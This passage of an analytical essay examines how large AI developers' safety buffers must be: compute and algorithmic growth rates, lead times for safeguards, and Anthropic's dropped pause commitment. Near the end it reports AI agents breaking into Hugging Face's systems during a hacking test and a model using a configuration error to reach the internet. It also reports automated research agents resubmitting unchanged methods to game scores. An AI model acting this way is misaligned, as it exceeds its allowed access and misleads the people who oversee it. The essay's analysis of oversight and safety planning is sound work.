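The first two forecasts assume the best available agent software, and the third is based on tests that made little effort to get the most out of the models. If a hazard threshold had been at 90% on Cybench, a developer wanting six months' notice would have set an alarm for June 2026. At the early end of the range, the model would have crossed the threshold two months before the alarm. On RE-Bench, the early end comes sixteen months before the central forecast. The date therefore predicted scores fairly well over short periods, but not precisely enough to guarantee a six-month buffer.

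### Predicting abilities that no model has yet

Forecasts like these depend on models that already get some answers right. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then start to improve, a pattern researchers call emergence. If a dangerous ability emerges like this, a developer may see no sign of it in several rounds of tests and then find that the model is already useful to an attacker.

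Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict a little further ahead when models will start to improve at a task. Fine-tuning weak models on examples of the task makes improvement start at a smaller scale, and more examples lower that scale further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, measured how far the scale shifted, and extrapolated back to the scale at which improvement would start in models that see only the few examples in their prompt.

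They used partly trained versions of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose four benchmarks on which larger models had already improved beyond chance, so they could hide the larger models' results and check their predictions against them. On all four, they predicted the pretraining loss at which the ability emerged to within 0.1 nats. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it emerged.

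That is a success for compute-based prediction, but 4x is less than a 6x buffer. A developer that can see 4x ahead would use up 1.5x of its planned 6x before learning that a dangerous ability was coming. At a steady growth rate, that is a little under a quarter of the time the buffer was meant to last. Snell and colleagues also predicted when models would begin to improve, but a hazard threshold may lie well above that point. Using the method on the pathogen task would also require fine-tuning models on examples of dangerous work, which creates its own risks.

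Some researchers argue that emergence is mostly an artefact of scoring. A test that accepts only perfect answers hides gradual progress, and the jump may disappear if testers measure the probability the model gives to the right answer. Snell and colleagues tried such a measure on two of their benchmarks and still saw emergence. Even if smoother scores usually help, an attacker may need to get every step of a protocol right, so the all-or-nothing score could be the relevant one.

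Their experiments also provide some of the best evidence for the premise of the compute buffer. A small model trained for longer performed about as well as a large one trained for less time when the two had the same pretraining loss, both before and after fine-tuning on the task. Since all the models came from a single family, the result supports comparisons between closely related models much more than comparisons between models built by different methods.

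### Results that would favour each unit

Researchers could test the premise directly by comparing models that reached the same effective compute in different ways, for example through a larger pretraining run, a new architecture or more reinforcement learning. They would give each model the best available tools and the same reasoning budget, and score it on tasks related to the hazard threshold rather than on general benchmarks.

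A tolerance of 1.5x is reasonable because Anthropic's original scheme guaranteed that margin. If one kind of model became dangerous at 24 units of effective compute and another at 20, the compute buffer would hold. If the second became dangerous at 12, a buffer measured up to 24 would be twice as large as it should be, and the guarantee would fail. A small spread across many such comparisons would support using compute as the measure, especially if they included a change as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

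Evidence that months are the better measure would have to come from a period when growth in compute sped up or slowed down. Calendar time would be the better guide if dangerous abilities still appeared on the dates the old trend predicted. Effective compute would be the better guide if, after a speed-up, they appeared early but at about the expected level of effective compute.

A cheaper experiment would measure the gains that come after training. A developer could keep one old model unchanged and retest it every three months with the newest prompts, tools and agent software. Steady gains would justify measuring the allowance for post-training enhancements in months and the rest of the buffer in compute. If most of a year's gain came in a single quarter, the developer would do better to retest the model whenever a major new technique appeared.

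## How reliably compute converts into months

A 6x buffer lasts six months if effective compute grows 35x a year. Anthropic gets that figure by multiplying 4.2x for computation, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training enhancements. Researchers know the growth in computation fairly well, but their estimates for algorithms differ by more than a factor of ten, and they have very little evidence on post-training enhancements.

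### What makes up the growth rate

The length of a buffer in months depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, and post-training enhancements supply 31% of the logarithm of Anthropic's total. Nearly a third of the conversion therefore depends on a figure that the company called informal. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for the figure, and doubts that the company meant anyone to take it seriously.

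Without that factor, effective compute grows about 11.8x a year and a 6x buffer lasts 8.7 months. If the factor should be 10x, roughly what the first reasoning models gained on maths and science questions, the buffer lasts 4.5 months. The hypothetical developer needs six months for testing and building, so it would have almost three months to spare in the first case and finish six weeks late in the second.

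Leaving out the informal estimate of post-training gains is less cautious, though it may look more rigorous. Anthropic's 2025 definition of effective compute covered only pretraining, so a developer using it could truthfully report that effective compute takes 8.7 months to grow sixfold. If post-training enhancements really add another 3x a year, the developer's finished models would improve by the same amount in six months.

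The growth in computation adds much less uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If Anthropic's other two factors are right, a 6x buffer lasts 6.1 months at 4x growth and 5.5 months at 6x. A developer also knows more about this factor than the public does. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending rather than better hardware, so a company can estimate much of next year's growth from its own budget.

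### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Anthropic took its figure of 2.8x a year from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose 95% interval corresponds to 1.8x to 6.3x a year. Epoch AI reports a much wider interval, 1.5x to 64x, from a later calculation with updated data. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

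Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used finished models and newer tests. They estimated the rate in three steps:

1. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score for each model.
2. They took families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and measured how much capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Call this slope *k*.
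3. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the capability of each frontier model and measured how fast the remainder, *b*, rose over time.

In symbols,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb / k), where Δb is the annual rise in b. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, this comes to about 6x a year.

The weak point is k, because it is in an exponent and the public data allowed an estimate for only three model families, all versions of Llama. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement in frontier models, and better methods must explain the rest. The estimated progress from better methods is about 4x a year using the Llama 2 models (interval 1x to 10x) and about 20x using the Llama 3.1 models (7x to 50x). Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong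 reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1x to 50x.

Other estimates fall inside that range. Gundlach and colleagues got about 2.1x a year by reconstructing the historical gains from experiments on individual innovations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5x from data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's review of the evidence gives its author's guess of 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though the author says the guess might change from day to day.

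The highest estimates measure something different, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a series of scores on a general index and, for each one, drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by 16x a year. An average weighted towards the lines Scher trusted more gave about 60x.

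The individual lines gave estimates from 2x to 30,000x a year, and a critic in the comments thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the high result came from two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got 16x and 44x. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress, but still thought the method overestimated it. Overall, Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

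Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That counts as a catch-up gain of more than 30x, although nobody's best model had improved. A developer at the frontier therefore shouldn't use the catch-up rate to convert its buffer, but one that trails the leaders probably should, since its next model can benefit from what they have already worked out.

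The table assumes that training compute grows 5x a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Algorithmic progress in a year | A 6x buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 9.1 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 8.1 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 7.5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, low end | Finished frontier models | 1x | 13.4 months |
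| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central | Finished frontier models | 6x | 6.3 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, high end | Finished frontier models | 50x | 3.9 months |
| Epoch AI | One author's guess, including post-training | 10x | 5.5 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 4.9 to 3.8 months |

Multiplying the 2025 study's 6x by another 3x for post-training enhancements would count at least some of those gains twice, because the study scored finished models. Anthropic's factors for algorithms and post-training multiply to 8.4x, which lies between the study's 6x and Epoch AI's 10x. So 35x a year still looks reasonable as a central estimate, even though part of it was a guess. But a developer that says its 6x buffer lasts six months should also say that it might last as little as four months or as long as thirteen.

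Some of this uncertainty exists only because outsiders lack data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, for example, but they know the figure for their own models. A frontier developer could also repeat old training recipes at several sizes and measure k directly.

Progress is uneven, so even knowing the exact average rate would not tell us how long a particular buffer lasts. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Suppose algorithms improve 6x in a year, but half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes in a single jump of about 2.4x. With compute growing 5x a year, a 6x buffer lasts 4.3 months if the jump falls inside it and 8.6 months if it doesn't.

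Estimating growth rates over short periods can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally, this implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year. A developer that re-estimates the growth rate from its last two models risks a similar mistake.

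### Sizing the buffer from the lead time

A developer that knows how long its safeguards take can convert those months into a compute margin. If testing and building take L months and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the developer needs a margin of at least g^(L/12) remaining when it notices the warning. The growth rates in the table multiply 5x a year from training compute by 1x, 6x or 50x a year from algorithms.

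| Time needed | At 5x a year | At 30x a year | At 250x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5x | 2.3x | 4.0x |
| 6 months | 2.2x | 5.5x | 16x |
| 12 months | 5x | 30x | 250x |
| 18 months | 11x | 164x | about 4,000x |

To guarantee these margins in the worst case, the developer has to multiply them by the evaluation interval. With a test at every 4x increase in effective compute, six months of notice requires a 22x buffer at the central growth rate and a 63x buffer at the high rate.

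The range gets wider as the lead time gets longer. The high estimate of the margin needed is less than three times the low one for a three-month job, but 50 times the low one for a twelve-month job. Shortening the work on safeguards therefore also makes the buffer easier to size.

The next table shows what happens when the developer guesses wrong. In each case, it chose a margin to give six months' notice.

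| Growth rate it planned for | Margin | Notice if growth is 5x | Notice if growth is 30x | Notice if growth is 250x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 2.2x | 6.0 months | 2.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 30x a year | 5.5x | 12.7 months | 6.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 250x a year | 16x | 20.6 months | 9.7 months | 6.0 months |

A developer that will keep training should use the high end of the range, because underestimating growth does more harm than overestimating it. If it plans for 30x a year and growth is 250x, it will have a dangerous model for more than two months before its safeguards work. If it plans for 250x and growth is 30x, the safeguards will be ready almost four months early. The developer can also correct an early alarm by writing a harder test, as Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed, but it can't correct a late alarm once someone has stolen the model.

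A developer that really will pause can reasonably plan for the central rate, as long as a model can't cross the hazard threshold during testing.

Early alarms have drawbacks, though. The imaginary developer needs to notice the warning by 4.4 units at the central growth rate, but by 1.5 units at the high rate, and its current model is already at 1. If it plans for the high rate and growth is really 5x a year, it will spend well over a year paying for security it doesn't yet need. Staff who hear for twenty months that danger is approaching may also not take the next alarm seriously.

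For a twelve-month lead time at the high rate, the warning would have to come at about 0.1 units, a tenth of the existing model's effective compute. A warning evaluation set there is useless, because every model the developer might test would trigger it. The developer would do better to start work on the safeguards now. It could begin with slow, cheap steps, such as design and hiring, and delay expensive restrictions until a later alarm.

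### When the trend changes

Planning directly in months does not avoid the problem, because calendar forecasts extrapolate trends, and trends change. Hacking is the best recent example. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks a time horizon for cyber tasks, using a stricter standard than usual that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by this standard was 16 minutes.

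In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

Suppose the imaginary developer had put a hazard threshold for hacking three doublings above Sonnet 4.5, at tasks that take an expert a little over two hours. Three doublings take 24 months at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate. If the company needed 18 months to rebuild its security, the revised estimate would move it from finishing six months early to finishing four months late.

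The error bars did little to account for a possible change in trend. AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Three doublings would then take between 12 and 15 months, a range of about three months, but the revision had moved the date by ten months. The check shows how much the estimate depends on any one model, assuming that progress follows a single trend, so it can't show how likely that trend is to change.

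AISI couldn't say whether the two newer models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump. Its tests were becoming too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A developer in this position can no longer forecast progress when it seems to be speeding up.

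The change also didn't depend entirely on new releases. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, which no model, including the earlier version, had done before.

A buffer in effective compute would have worked better than one in calendar time only if hacking ability improved faster because effective compute was growing faster. The warning would then still have come 6x in effective compute before the threshold, but the buffer would have lasted about 3.6 months instead of 6.0. If instead each doubling of effective compute had started to add more hacking ability, the threshold would have been closer than the developer thought, and the compute buffer would have failed too. AISI's results don't show which explanation is correct.

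The February estimate implied progress 1.7 times as fast as the November estimate. A cautious developer can at least allow for a revision that large, so if it needs six months, it should aim for about ten.

### Acceleration within the buffer

The conversion is even less reliable if growth speeds up during the buffer. The usual worry is that AI systems will take over part of AI research and speed up the development of their successors, which would then do the same.

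Anthropic's 2025 threshold for this was double its estimated pace of 35x a year, which means 35² (about 1,000x) in one year. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace with a slower baseline of 9x a year, which gives 81x in one year.

At double the pace, a 6x buffer would last 3.0 months on the 2025 figures and 4.9 months on the 2026 illustration. The baseline also strongly affects when the threshold applies. Growth of 81x in a year is twice the normal pace if the baseline is 9x a year, but only about a quarter faster than normal if it is 35x.

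The 2026 version also adds conditions. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models, and further acceleration has to look likely if the trend continues. These conditions should prevent some false alarms, but they take time to check. If growth reached 1,000x a year and Anthropic waited a full year for data, a model could pass through almost four 6x buffers during that year. The policy avoids this by letting the company act on what it expects as well as what it observes.

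Progress has already sped up once by nearly the required amount. In their 2025 data, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. They link the faster progress to reasoning models, although it began a few months before those models appeared. So progress can almost double in speed without automated research, and a developer that had sized its buffer from the older trend would have had about half the time it planned for.

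Ho and colleagues also tested how soon anyone could notice such a change. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, their method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up together. At double Anthropic's estimated pace, a 6x buffer lasts 3.0 months, so the developer might learn about the acceleration just as the buffer ran out. The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace never changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, which would take more time.

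Larger accelerations are more speculative. Tom Davidson, who also led the study of post-training enhancements, has built a model of how AI progress depends on compute. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. A warning would therefore give about three years' notice of the next stage if it came at the 20% mark, but less than a year if it came at full automation.

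Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts at the end of that process, with AI that can replace every human researcher at a company. Its example has 30 equally capable AI systems for each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software, defined broadly to include data and fine-tuning, and half from compute.

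Forethought estimates that effective compute usually grows roughly 10x a year. Three years of progress in one year would therefore mean 1,000x growth, and six years of progress in one would mean 1,000,000x. A 6x buffer would last about three months at the lower rate and under seven weeks at the higher. Software normally supplies only half of the progress, so if all of it had to come from software, fitting three years of progress into one would require software to improve six times as fast as usual. Forethought describes its analysis as speculative and heavily dependent on guesswork.

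Much of the disagreement is about the return to research effort, r, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far makes software 2^r times as efficient. If r is greater than 1, automated research can set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI reports published estimates both above and below 1. Many of them assume that software improves 3x a year, and using 10x instead would make r several times larger. But if much of the past improvement came from running a few good ideas at larger scale, research effort explains less of it and r should be lower.

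According to that review, a shortage of compute would probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but there is still about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000x in a year if AI took over AI research. At that rate, a 6x buffer would last about eight weeks even with no growth in training compute. Covering a five-month lead time would require a buffer of about 120x, which is impractical.

A more gradual acceleration is easier to handle. Suppose a buffer would last m months at today's pace, but the pace itself doubles every T months. The buffer then lasts

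(T / ln 2) × ln(1 + m × ln 2 / T) months.

| Pace doubles every | A buffer planned for 6 months lasts | A buffer planned for 12 months lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.8 months | 5.7 months |

If the pace doubles over a year, a six-month buffer loses less than a month. The developer could make a larger error by choosing the wrong growth rate at the start. Longer buffers lose a larger share of their time, which is another reason to shorten the lead time if possible.

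### If compute growth slows

Progress might also slow down, which would make a compute buffer last longer than planned. Growth in training compute seems likely to slow eventually. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, half the growth rate of frontier training runs. Leading companies can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that they may have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world produces chips.

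The effect on a buffer depends on whether algorithmic progress slows down as well. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it would:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute.
3. The compute for experiments grows at the same rate as the compute for training.
4. **Therefore**, if growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress slows in proportion, and so does growth in the time horizon.

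Both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, which is consistent with this account but can't prove it. Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether time horizons rise with compute in the same way for models built with different methods. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which comes in several sizes, they found that a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. They don't consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

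They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

Suppose growth in training compute slows from 5x a year to 2.5x, in line with chip production. If algorithms keep improving 6x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and a 6x buffer lasts 7.9 months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, algorithms improve about 2.8x a year, so effective compute grows 6.9x a year and the buffer lasts 11.1 months.

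This model treats compute as the only input to research, so it rules out a software-driven acceleration by assumption. It can't settle the disagreement with Forethought about whether a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress without much more compute. The small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues somewhat support the view that compute limits progress, because the largest gains they found grew with the scale of training.

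A developer shouldn't shrink its buffer just because it expects a slowdown. If effective training compute grew 6.9x a year, a 2.6x margin would last six months. If growth stayed at 30x a year, the same margin would last 3.4 months, and the developer would need at least two and a half more months to finish its safeguards.

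## Whether safeguards can be hurried or development stopped

A buffer that lasts fewer months does little harm if the developer can finish its safeguards sooner or stop training until they are ready. Anyone who measures the buffer only in effective compute is assuming that the developer can do at least one of these.

### How much time extra labour can save

Some work on safeguards, such as writing monitoring software or searching code for security flaws, goes faster with more people or more AI agents. Other work involves waiting. An auditor may need a month to read the evidence, a supplier may take ten weeks to deliver hardware, a secure building takes time to construct, and a study of a month of user behaviour has to run for the full month.

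Let F be the months of waiting in a project, W the months of work that extra labour can shorten, and s the factor by which that work speeds up. If the waiting and the work happen one after the other, the project takes

F + W / s months.

Suppose half of a 12-month project is waiting, and AI tools make the other half three times as fast. The project then takes 6 + 6/3 = 8 months. Even unlimited labour couldn't bring it below six months, the time spent waiting.

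| Waiting in a 12-month project | Other work 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.0 months | 3.9 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 8.0 months | 6.6 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 10.0 months | 9.3 months | 9 months |

At 35x a year, cutting the project from 12 months to 8 reduces the margin the developer needs from 35x to about 11x. That would be a big improvement if nothing else changed, but tools that speed up work on safeguards will probably speed up model development too. If models progress one and a half times as fast, a buffer planned for 12 months lasts 8, and the developer finishes just in time. If they progress twice as fast, the buffer lasts six months, which is only enough for the waiting and leaves no time for the rest of the project.

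Better scheduling can help as much as extra labour. If the work and the waiting can overlap completely, the half-and-half project takes six months without any help from AI, and AI can't shorten it because the waiting still takes six months. If the developer can finish all the waiting before the alarm, only two months of accelerated work remain afterwards. The developer can order hardware early, but an audit of a safeguard can't start until the safeguard exists.

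### Serial and parallel research

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that this is the main constraint on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In his hypothetical example, the problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could work on at the same time. The other 100 are split into four pieces, and each takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

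In this example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares thinks observing how existing models behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but developing a new theory of how minds work is much harder to divide and may have to wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up with better concepts.

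One commenter on the essay objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel.

If Soares is right about a safeguard, a buffer of 6x effective training compute or twelve months is too small for 25 years of work, and only a very long pause would be enough. But security against theft and filters against misuse look much more like engineering, so his argument applies mainly to safeguards for highly capable systems that might pursue goals of their own.

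A third commenter suggested that researchers might not need a complete theory. They could develop practical methods that work on today's models, then use those models to improve the methods before anyone builds the next ones. A developer that expects safeguards to keep up with effective compute has to believe something similar.

### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

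For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator. The agents posted their results in a shared forum so they could build on each other's work. They weren't allowed to train on test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

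A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would give 20%, and closing none of the gap on one would give zero overall. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

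For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations of up to five turns, but they didn't eliminate it. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

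Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

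In another test of the approach, on something closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that each model can help align the next, though the test covers only ten failures and doesn't show whether the gains survive extensive further training.

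The speed depends on quick feedback. Five agents can finish 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for two days, the same 150 trials would take 60 days. More agents would help only up to a point, because later methods build on earlier results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. An agent also can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

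Speed may even be misleading when research is hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no model deliberately sabotaged the work. A developer would then believe its safeguards were ready when they weren't. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The monitors caught these cases, but the agents made little effort to hide them.

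### What could have gone faster in Anthropic's ASL-3 project

Anthropic's level 3 precautions (ASL-3) are a real example of a project that mixes the different kinds of work. Anthropic published a list of the planned parts in October 2024 and activated the safeguards about seven months later, in May 2025. The full lead time was longer, because Anthropic had first described the level in 2023 and many of the security measures were already in place by October. The list doesn't give durations, so the sorting in this table is a judgement based on what each part involves.

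| Part of the plan | What extra labour could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers | Writing examples, training and retraining | Learning which tricks real users try |
| Checks on outside software | Scanning for known flaws | Waiting for suppliers to release fixes |
| Limits on access to the weights | Writing and reviewing code | Getting staff used to new procedures |
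| Looser safeguards for trusted partners | Background research | Waiting for the partners' answers |
| Computers from vetted manufacturers | Very little | Ordering and delivery |
| Attacks staged by outside experts | Some of the attacks and repairs | Hiring the experts and testing again |

The classifiers are probably the easiest safeguard to speed up. Anthropic planned to update them continually with material from its monitoring and from people paid to find weaknesses, and an AI system could do much of the retraining. Most of the project was software, which suggests that a well-staffed company could do such work quickly.

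Waiting for a supplier to release a fix can take months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, corrected a flaw in its source code in February 2026. Nobody knew then that the flaw was a security risk, and the developers released the corrected version only months later, after OpenAI's agents found that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

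Waiting for evidence can take longer still. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company avoided this wait by introducing the safeguards before it was sure its models needed them. That is a sensible way to shorten a project when the safeguards are affordable, and Anthropic says the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable.

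Higher levels of security look harder to reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concludes security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Hiring more engineers wouldn't replace that help. Even an ordinary outside review adds about a month, since Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days.

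### The promise to pause

A guaranteed margin of only 1.5x was enough for Anthropic's 2023 scheme because the company promised to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe that commitment as part of the old policy, and the February 2026 version dropped it.

Anthropic said that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one company paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could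 slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic still makes a limited promise about models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead in building one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. A clarification in April 2026 added that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and the July version keeps the reasoning about competitors.

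thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for abandoning commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in favour of the change, replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. They were meant partly as a minimum standard that governments could later turn into law. That may be a fair account of what some of the founders intended, but it is hard to square with an earlier defence of the policies titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

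The argument about competitors is stronger for misuse than for accidents with a company's own model, because other companies' models may soon make the same misuse possible anyway. Anthropic gave up the promise as a precaution, acknowledging that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen.

Whoever is right, a buffer designed for a developer that promises to pause is too small for one that doesn't. Without that promise, the imaginary developer, which needs six months for testing and building, would need a buffer of about 24x instead of 6x.

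### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change, companies started to pause. OpenAI first paused internal access to a model trained to work on a problem for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the pause came after staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

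In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

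On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, though its *Path to Astra* (2026) says some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

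OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Trigger | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra | Stronger isolation of research systems, wider monitoring |
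| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Smaller test runs, stricter security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access | Simulated escapes, software repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |

Anthropic, whose models had also been involved in security incidents, reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

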